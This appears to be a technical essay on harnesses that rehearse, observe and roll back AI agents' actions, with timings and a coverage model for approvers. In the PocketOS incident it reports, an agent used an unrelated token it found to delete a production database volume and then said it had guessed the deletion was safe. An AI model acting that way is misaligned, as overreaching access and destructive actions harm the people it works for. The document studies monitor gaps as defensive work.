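A virtual-machine snapshot saves the contents of a machine's disks, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. Comparing two snapshots produces a list of changed disk blocks, typically a few kilobytes each. The list includes changes made by every program on the machine, but it doesn't show what they mean for the business's data. A block in the database's files may have changed because `custsync` deleted 50 customers or because the database reorganised an index. To find out which, an administrator can start a copy of the database from the earlier snapshot and compare the two customer tables row by row. Storage snapshots work similarly on the disk system or file server, so they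 can also cover the share.

Change-data capture software reads a database's log of changes and produces a stream of events, such as the deletion of customer 4821. The events identify tables and rows, but they may lack the old values. With PostgreSQL's default settings, for instance, the event for a deleted row contains only its primary key, not the customer's name or address. The stream also doesn't include the reason for the deletions, so it would look the same if the wholesaler had sold a division with 11,700 customers and removed their records.

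Change-data capture usually reports a transaction only after it has committed, when other programs can already read the new data and act on it. An alarm five seconds after the deletion could help an administrator start the repair sooner, but it could not prevent the deletion or recall the requests `custsync` had sent in the meantime. In *Cordon*'s tests, the monitors that detected harm only afterwards had the same weakness.

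An audit trigger runs inside the database as part of the transaction that makes the change. It can copy each old row to another table, and in most databases it can also raise an error that cancels the transaction. The wholesaler could use this to block any run that deletes more than 50 customers. But if `custsync` commits after every row, each transaction deletes at most one customer, so the trigger has to add up deletions over several minutes. Some bulk operations bypass triggers. `custsync` might also ignore the error and still send the partner a request to close the accounts.

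To catch those requests, the wholesaler can route traffic between `custsync` and the partner through a proxy that records requests and can also hold or refuse them. The proxy can read encrypted traffic only by presenting its own certificate, and an old binary that accepts only the partner's certificate will not connect. The proxy can instead pass the traffic through unread, but then it records little more than the destination, time and size of each message.

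For the bad run of `custsync`, the layers would provide the following evidence:

| Layer | What it records | When | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots of the database server | Changed blocks, or 11,700 missing rows if someone compares the tables | After the run | The program and reason behind each change |
| Snapshots of the share | The old and new `active.csv` | After the run | Who read the new file in between |
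| Snapshots of `custsync`'s own server | The new time of the last run | After the run | Everything on other machines |
| Change-data capture | 11,700 deletion events | After each commit | The reason, and perhaps the old values |
| Audit trigger | 11,700 deletions, with old values | Before each commit | Operations that bypass triggers |
| Recording proxy | 11,700 closure requests, if it can read them | Before they leave, if it holds them | What the partner does next |

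Some effects remain unseen even with all six. The partner may cancel deliveries already on the road. The billing department may load the new `active.csv` into a spreadsheet on somebody's laptop and stop invoicing 11,700 customers.

The records also include other people's changes. If the order desk uses the same database account as `custsync`, an administrator can't easily tell their changes apart, so `custsync` should have its own account. Restoring a snapshot of the whole server would erase the order desk's changes too. Running the real program and restoring the old state if necessary is therefore reasonable only when everyone else can stay out of the system and the partner's address is blocked.

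### Rehearsing `custsync` on a clone

A rehearsal needs copies of the database, the share and `custsync`'s own server. The administrator should cut the copies off from the outside network before starting them, because they contain the production addresses and passwords. The cloned server also has the original's schedule, so it might start the nightly run by itself and close real accounts.

The copies also have to be recent. Suppose the administrator restores all of them from last night's backup, which contains a complete `current.txt`. The rehearsal deletes nobody, so the approver allows a real run, which reads the incomplete file. The rehearsal could still expose the danger here with a database copy that is a few hours old, but `current.txt` has to be the version that the real run would read.

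With the current file, the rehearsal deletes 11,700 customers. A stand-in for the partner's service accepts and records the closure requests. The approver knows that the task concerns one missing customer and refuses the run. The agent then sees that `current.txt` is still growing and waits until the file is complete. A second rehearsal adds one customer to the database and one line to `active.csv`, and sends one request to open an account.

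The real run could still differ from the rehearsal, for example if another program starts rewriting `current.txt` in the meantime. The harness can guard against this by limiting the real run to the rehearsed effects. For this run, the audit trigger blocks every deletion, and the proxy allows one request to open an account for the named customer and blocks all others. A person approves that request, because the rehearsal used a stand-in and did not show how the real partner will handle it. Some partners provide a test service, which would give better evidence than a stand-in.

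### The PocketOS deletion

The same difficulty arises with modern online services. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records, and it kept its production database on the hosting service Railway. An agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database. The founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

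The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a service's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway's API a single request containing the `volumeDelete` operation and the volume's identifier. The API did not require confirmation. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

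Anyone reading the request could see that it would delete a volume, but not that the volume held production data. A dry run that only repeated the volume's identifier would not have helped. An approver would have needed to know which environment and service the volume belonged to, and when it was last written to.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, and it could show other changes to a project as a diff before they took effect. But the agent's request went to an older API endpoint that deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the token was far too powerful. Crane had created it to manage web domains and wrote that Railway had no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens did exist, but the process for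 creating a token did not make that option obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, citing the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" in Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere in case of disaster. Railway recovered the data, and both companies had confirmed this by 30 April, Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

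For more than a day, however, PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental companies had no record of renting to them. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the backup also made the database inconsistent with Stripe, the payment company, which continued to bill businesses that had signed up since the backup but had no account in the restored database.

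Under the procedure above, this request needed a person's approval and a backup. PocketOS could have tested the deletion on a copy of the database, but it would have learned nothing about the volume named in the request. The backup has to be stored where the agent's credentials give it no access, and someone has to have tested restoring it. It would have been simpler not to give the agent any token that could delete volumes.

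Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a week later that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. The delay makes the same request far less dangerous, provided someone notices in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work.

### Buffer, compensate or neither

Railway's change moved `volumeDelete` into a different category of action. A harness can buffer an email by holding it until approval, and compensate for a hotel reservation by cancelling it, but it can do neither for a permanently deleted account. A tag on each tool can record in advance whether its action can be buffered, compensated for, or neither.

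*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such tags. Like TomasuLLM, it makes agents faster by running their next tool call early. It guesses the call from similar past ones. A wrong guess is harmless if the tool only reads data, but not if it transfers money. The system therefore runs a guessed call early only if the tool's tag says that the tool is read-only or that its effects can be buffered or compensated for.

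Song and colleagues compared this rule with two others in a simulation with 14 unsafe tools and seven safe ones. Executing every guess caused an average of 124 wrong, irreversible actions per 400 calls. Executing unsafe tools only when the guess closely resembled the user's request still caused 40. Using the tags reduced the number to zero, which was inevitable because the rule never executes an unsafe tool early, but it delayed about 41 correct calls. The 40 wrong actions are the more informative result, because they show that a high confidence score doesn't remove the need to know what a tool can do.

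The tags also have to describe the right property. Programmers often ask whether an operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but an idempotent operation can still destroy data. Song and colleagues give the example of deleting a file, which has the same result whether it is done once or twice.

SpecMem groups bufferable and compensatable actions together. An approver should treat the two separately, because compensation can still leave a loss, such as the hotel's cancellation fee.

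A single tag is also too coarse for a program like `custsync`. The harness can buffer its file changes on a clone, and an administrator can compensate for deleted rows by restoring them, but closing a partner's account may be final. If it is, the whole program needs the tag "neither", even on nights when it closes no accounts. Song and colleagues recommend tagging individual calls when the right tag depends on the arguments, such as a payment that is safe only if it carries a key that prevents duplicates. But `custsync` gets the same arguments every night, so its tag has to depend on the rehearsed effects instead.

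When nobody knows what a tool does, it is safest to assume that it offers neither preview nor undo. *Cordon* either rejects tools that cannot provide a description of their effects or records them as violations, but only rejecting them prevents harm.

Compensation has limits even when the tag is right. Yan argues that a harness would need an inverse for every API call it permits. In Yan's example, an agent starts a cloud server and then fails a later check, so the harness has to have the provider shut it down. This is simple because the new server contains nothing of value, but undoing a deletion requires the deleted data, so the harness has to save a copy beforehand.

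Suppose the wholesaler has to compensate for the bad run of `custsync`. The audit table contains the 11,700 deleted customers, and a snapshot of the share contains the old `active.csv`. The partner can reopen the accounts but may give them new numbers that don't match the restored rows. It may already have told the customers that their accounts are closed. If its service stops responding after 6,000 of the 11,700 requests, somebody has to use the proxy's record to work out which accounts are still closed.

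## What effect checking costs in time, storage and missed effects

An agent has to wait while the harness takes a snapshot, runs the command, compares the state before and after, judges the difference and, if necessary, rolls back. Wu and colleagues timed these steps for CAPER, which rehearses every shell command in a container:

| Step | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the container | 347 ms | 489 ms |
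| Scan of the workspace before the command | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Execution under tracing | 81 ms | 832 ms |
| Scan of the workspace afterwards | 66 ms | 77 ms |
| Judgement by the approver | 3,220 ms | 6,390 ms |
| Deletion of the snapshot, if allowed | 15 ms | 22 ms |
| Rollback, if blocked | 972 ms | 1,053 ms |

The agent would have run the command anyway, and tracing adds only 14 ms, so checking an allowed command adds about 0.5 s of sandbox time. A blocked command adds about 1.5 s, because CAPER has to start a new container from the snapshot.

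On SABER, the benchmark of risky coding requests, CAPER made 10.3 decisions per task and blocked 23.7% of commands. That comes to about 7.9 allowed commands and 2.4 blocked ones:

```
sandbox:    7.9 × 0.51 s + 2.4 × 1.47 s  ≈   8 s
judgement:  10.3 × 3.22 s                ≈  33 s
```

These totals are approximate because they are calculated by multiplying medians. A few slow judgements can pull the average well above the median, so the true total may be higher.

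Judgement takes about four times as long as all the sandbox work, and any approver that uses a language model needs that time. Without the effects report, the same model took 3.3 s at the median and 11.4 s at the 95th percentile. With the report, the 95th percentile was 6.4 s, so the evidence apparently shortened the hardest decisions. Model fees were similar, at $0.019 per task with the report and $0.017 without it. Both are about three times the $0.006 that the agent cost with no approver, although the agent ran on a cheap model.

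Observing effects adds about 8 s and a fifth of a cent per task for a team that already uses a model as approver. It would add the full 41 s for a team that relies on fixed rules, since those take almost no time to run. A faster model could cut most of that. One of the text-based approvers in the comparison, gpt-oss-safeguard, needed only 0.64 s per decision, which would reduce the 33 s of judgement to about 7 s. But nobody has shown that a model this fast judges effects well, and the weaker approver that Wu and colleagues tried let more harm through.

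The timings also leave out what the agent does after a block. When the approver stopped `make migrate`, the agent ran five more commands to complete the migration safely. Checking those five would take about 19 s at the median speeds, and the agent's model also needed time to write them. A false block can cause the same delay without preventing any harm.

### Why other systems report smaller delays

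Some published overheads are as low as 1%, mostly because they include less of the waiting time. Zhong and colleagues found that YoloFS reads and writes files at within about 2% of the speed of Ext4, the ordinary Linux filesystem it runs on. YoloFS records changes as they happen, so it needs no scans, and it doesn't wait for a separate approver. The 2% figure also excludes the time the user spends reviewing the changes.

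They measured that speed on a 1 GB file already in the staging area. The first write to a real file takes longer because YoloFS has to copy the whole file. Their disk read new data at 0.5 GB/s, so the first change to a 5 GB log, even to one line, would be delayed by at least 10 s. On the same staged 1 GB file, OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower than Ext4 for writes and reads from memory.

In a more realistic test, the researchers built the Linux kernel, then applied a series of patches, rebuilding after each one. YoloFS was as fast as Ext4, except that it took another 3.5 s at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS, partly because each snapshot required a remount.

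*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overhead of 1% to 3% on system and database administration tasks. The system saves files and running processes and records how to reverse changes to remote services, but no approver judges the changes. The percentage depends on how long the task takes. An extra 1.8 s is 39% of a package installation that takes 4.7 s, but 0.3% of a ten-minute task.

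That installation comes from Yan's 2025 prototype, which copied a 250 MB workspace before each command that might change it. The paper reports an overhead of 14.5%, but its timings, 4.69 s without the sandbox and 6.51 s with it, work out to the 39% above.

*Cordon* reports task times that include the wait for approval. Tasks took a mean of 25.6 s without protection and 31.4 s when approvals were granted, an increase of 23%. When the approver refused, the mean fell to 23.6 s because the agent stopped earlier. With the approval wait excluded, tasks under Cordon were 25% to 28% faster than unprotected ones, which implies that the one approval per task took 12 or 13 s.

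The speed-up is misleading because harmless tasks would not see it. All 45 workflows were risky, and Cordon apparently saved time by ending long unsafe runs early, with 119 model calls in total instead of 162. Cordon's bookkeeping took roughly 4 s per task, or 22% to 23% of the time excluding the approval wait.

Cordon can roll back in about 4 ms, compared with CAPER's 972 ms, because it only has to discard staged files. To make this possible, it first copies the working folder for each command, which adds a delay that grows with the size of the project.

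### Saving running programs as well as files

A filesystem snapshot can be quick because few files change between commands. Running programs are harder to save because they change more of their memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of change on coding tasks in which an agent tries a step, returns to an earlier state and tries another. On average, each step changed about 0.005% of the file data but 12.2% of the process memory.

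The DeltaBox paper compares several ways to save and restore the agent's environment. E2B and CubeSandbox are services that save a whole virtual machine, including its memory. DeltaBox, the paper's own system, saves the files and the agent's process inside a virtual machine that keeps running. The first row below gives a typical range, and the others give measured averages.

| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
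|---|---|---|---|
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | Files | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
| File copy and replay | Files, plus a list of commands to run again | 313 ms, once per task | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | Virtual machine | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | Virtual machine | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Files and the agent's process | 11 ms | 1.9 ms |

Copying files took only 4% of the 14.2 s in the second row. Restarting the agent and repeating its earlier commands took the rest. E2B and CubeSandbox avoid repeating the commands, but they have to pause and resume a whole machine.

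DeltaBox saves the agent's state by making a frozen duplicate of its process. The two processes share memory until one changes it, so the duplicate takes little time to create. To return to the saved state, DeltaBox duplicates the frozen process. It saves while the agent is waiting for the model's next response, so saving doesn't delay the agent.

A harness like CAPER could use the same timing by taking the next snapshot as soon as the approver allowed a command. Most of the 347 ms would then overlap with the model's work. The 3.2 s of judgement can't overlap in the same way, because the model needs the command's output before it can continue. DeltaBox depends on a custom kernel module for its speed and produces no diff for an approver.

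If the harness restores files but not the memory of running programs, those programs can undo the rollback. For example, an agent might start a web server that loads `prices.json` into memory, then run a command that empties the file and makes the server reload it. The approver blocks the command and the harness restores the file, but the server still has the empty list in memory and overwrites the restored file the next time it saves its prices. Conversely, if the harness restores a program's memory but not its files, the program may write to files that no longer have the contents it expects.

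CAPER avoids this mismatch because its rollback ends all running processes. The command shell also has state. If a blocked command moved the shell from `build/` to the top of the project and the harness restores only the files, the agent's next `rm -rf *` will delete the project instead of the build output. *Waypoint* (2026), a system from Columbia University's DAPLab, saves the shell's context, background jobs and activated environments as well as the files.

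After a rollback, the agent's conversation may still contain output describing files that no longer exist. Deleting that output would also delete the evidence that the attempt failed, so Guo and colleagues keep the history and add a description of the restored state. They also point out that if an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report about it, undoing only the report leaves the two inconsistent. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that saving more of the machine does not guarantee safe recovery, because the snapshot does not include external state.

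### Large workspaces and long histories

Most of these timings come from small projects, whereas a company's main repository can take up many gigabytes. The hidden-harm tests used tiny projects, and CAPER's median snapshot added 407 bytes.

The delay depends on whether the harness copies everything or only what changes. Yan's prototype copied 250 MB in about 1.8 s. At that speed, copying a 10 GB workspace would take 73 s per command, and twenty agents with a copy each would need 200 GB. Yan's disk used ZFS, which can take snapshots without copying every file, but the prototype made full copies so that it would also work on other filesystems.

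Copy-on-write snapshots remove most of the copying but not the comparison. A harness that computes a checksum of every file has to read the whole workspace. On the machine Zhong and colleagues used, reading 10 GB would take 20 s from disk and 4 s from memory. Two scans per command would therefore add at least 8 s, about as much as CAPER's sandbox adds to an entire task. The harness can halve this by reusing the scan after one command as the scan before the next, if nothing else changes the files in between. It can avoid the scans by recording changes as they happen, as YoloFS does.

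Fully cloning a database is slower still. Copying 2 TB at 0.5 GB/s takes more than an hour, so rehearsing an agent's actions on a database that large is practical only with copy-on-write branches.

Memory snapshots quickly take up space. When DeltaBox kept every frozen process, its memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 snapshots and would eventually have filled the virtual machine's memory. Dong and colleagues limit this growth by skipping snapshots for commands that only read data, capping the number of frozen processes, and deleting snapshots that the agent can no longer return to.

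Deleting snapshots too early is also a problem, because users sometimes discover harm late. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it only later and 8% remained unaware. To undo harm discovered late, CAPER would need a file snapshot from the start of the session, which takes up little space if few files change.

### How coverage limits what an approver can prevent

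Coverage takes in all of an agent's possible effects, but only the harmful ones matter for estimating harm. A simple model needs three quantities:

- *H* is the harm the agent would cause with no check;
- *c* is the share of that harm which the harness observes before the commit;
- *d* is the share of the observed harm which the approver correctly blocks.

The harness observes *cH*, and the approver blocks *d* of that, so the check prevents *cdH*. The remaining harm is:

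```
H × (1 − c × d)
```

If the agent would cause 100 equally harmful effects without a check, the number that remain is:

| Share correctly blocked (*d*) | Remaining when *c* = 0.9 | Remaining when *c* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 68 |
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 60 |

With coverage of 0.4, even a perfect approver misses 60 of 100 harmful effects because it never sees them. An approver that catches only half of what it sees misses fewer, 55, if coverage is 0.9. In general, a small increase in the lower of *c* (coverage) and *d* (the share of observed harmful effects that the approver catches) stops more harmful effects than the same increase in the higher one.

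CAPER's drop from 71.6% to 7.8% on the hidden-harm tasks corresponds to a *cd* of 0.89. The container held every file at risk in those tasks, so *c* was probably close to 1, and 0.89 mostly measures the approver. If the same approver were used in a company where the harness could observe only 40% of the harm, about 64% of the harm would remain.

Few people have measured *c* in real use, but the public reports give a rough upper limit for one common design, a harness that compares only the project directory. In 42% of the cases, the harm was outside that directory, in system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). The harness would miss that harm, so its *c* could be at most about 0.58 for cases like these. The figure for everyday use could be higher or lower.

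Effect checking can also miss delayed effects. If a command schedules a job that will delete old files next week, a rehearsal shows a new line in the schedule but no deletions. Wu and colleagues instruct their approver to look for behaviour that a command sets up for later, but the approver has to predict those effects from text. *Cordon* lists unsupported plugins and services that change over time among the things it may not be able to see. Older systems add further gaps.

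An administrator can estimate *c* by planting known effects in a test system and calculating the share that appears in the harness's report. These effects might include a deletion in the home directory, a changed row in a remote test database, a scheduled job and a request to a web service. The estimate applies only to the kinds of effect the administrator thought to plant.

The model leaves out other safeguards, which may stop some of the harm that the harness cannot observe. If they stop a share *t* of it, the remaining harm is:

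```
H × (1 − c × d − (1 − c) × t)
```

With *c* at 0.4 and *d* at 0.9, 64 of the 100 harmful effects remain. If text matching, restricted credentials and human approval together stop half of the unobserved harm, the number falls to 34. When a system is hard to observe, these safeguards may therefore prevent more harm than a better approver would.

The formula also leaves out false blocks and treats effects as independent. If one command deletes a folder and sends a harmful request, an approver who sees the deletion may block both. More seriously, the effects that are hardest to observe may also be the hardest to undo, so *H* should measure damage rather than count incidents.

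### Choosing what to rehearse

Rehearsing every command gives the best coverage but takes the most time, about 41 s per SABER task with CAPER. It also uses a lot of computing power when many agents share a machine. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes saving the full state after every turn as correct but too resource-intensive in that setting.

Most of those snapshots are unnecessary. Crab's developers found that more than 75% of agent turns produced nothing that a later recovery would need, and their system reduced saved data by up to 87%. Dong and colleagues found that 77% of snapshots in one test followed commands that only read data.

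If a quarter of CAPER's commands could change state, rehearsing and judging only those would take about 10 s per task instead of 41 s. But the harness has to choose them before they run, which again means matching their text. DeltaBox's optional rule treats a command line as read-only only if every program in it is on a list and nothing redirects output to a file. Even then, DeltaBox saves any file changes in case the rule was wrong. Crab instead watches what each turn does to the system and decides afterwards what to save. That is early enough to recover from a crash, but too late to protect a file that a command has just deleted.

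A harness can save most of this time without trusting the command's text. It runs every command in the sandbox and compares the state before and after, but calls the approver only if the command changed a file, tried to use the network or read a protected file. Again assuming that a quarter of commands need judgement, this would take about 8 s of sandbox time and 8 s of judgement per task. That is about 6 s longer than trusting the text, but it protects against commands that look read-only and aren't.

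The third option is to rehearse only actions that affect high-value targets, such as a production database or a Git history. This lowers *c* if every incident counts equally, but it can still prevent most of the damage. Suppose 95 of 100 harmful actions each take an hour to repair, and the other five each take 100 hours. Those five account for 500 of the 595 repair hours, so rehearsing only them would cover 84% of the damage.

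A command like `make clean` may not name the files it will affect, so the harness has to protect important files directly. It can make them read-only during ordinary execution and send a command to the sandbox only after the command fails to write to one. By then, the command may already have changed other files, so the harness has to stage those changes or accept their loss. Someone also has to list the protected files in advance, and a file like `.env.old`, the only copy of a system's credentials, is easy to forget.
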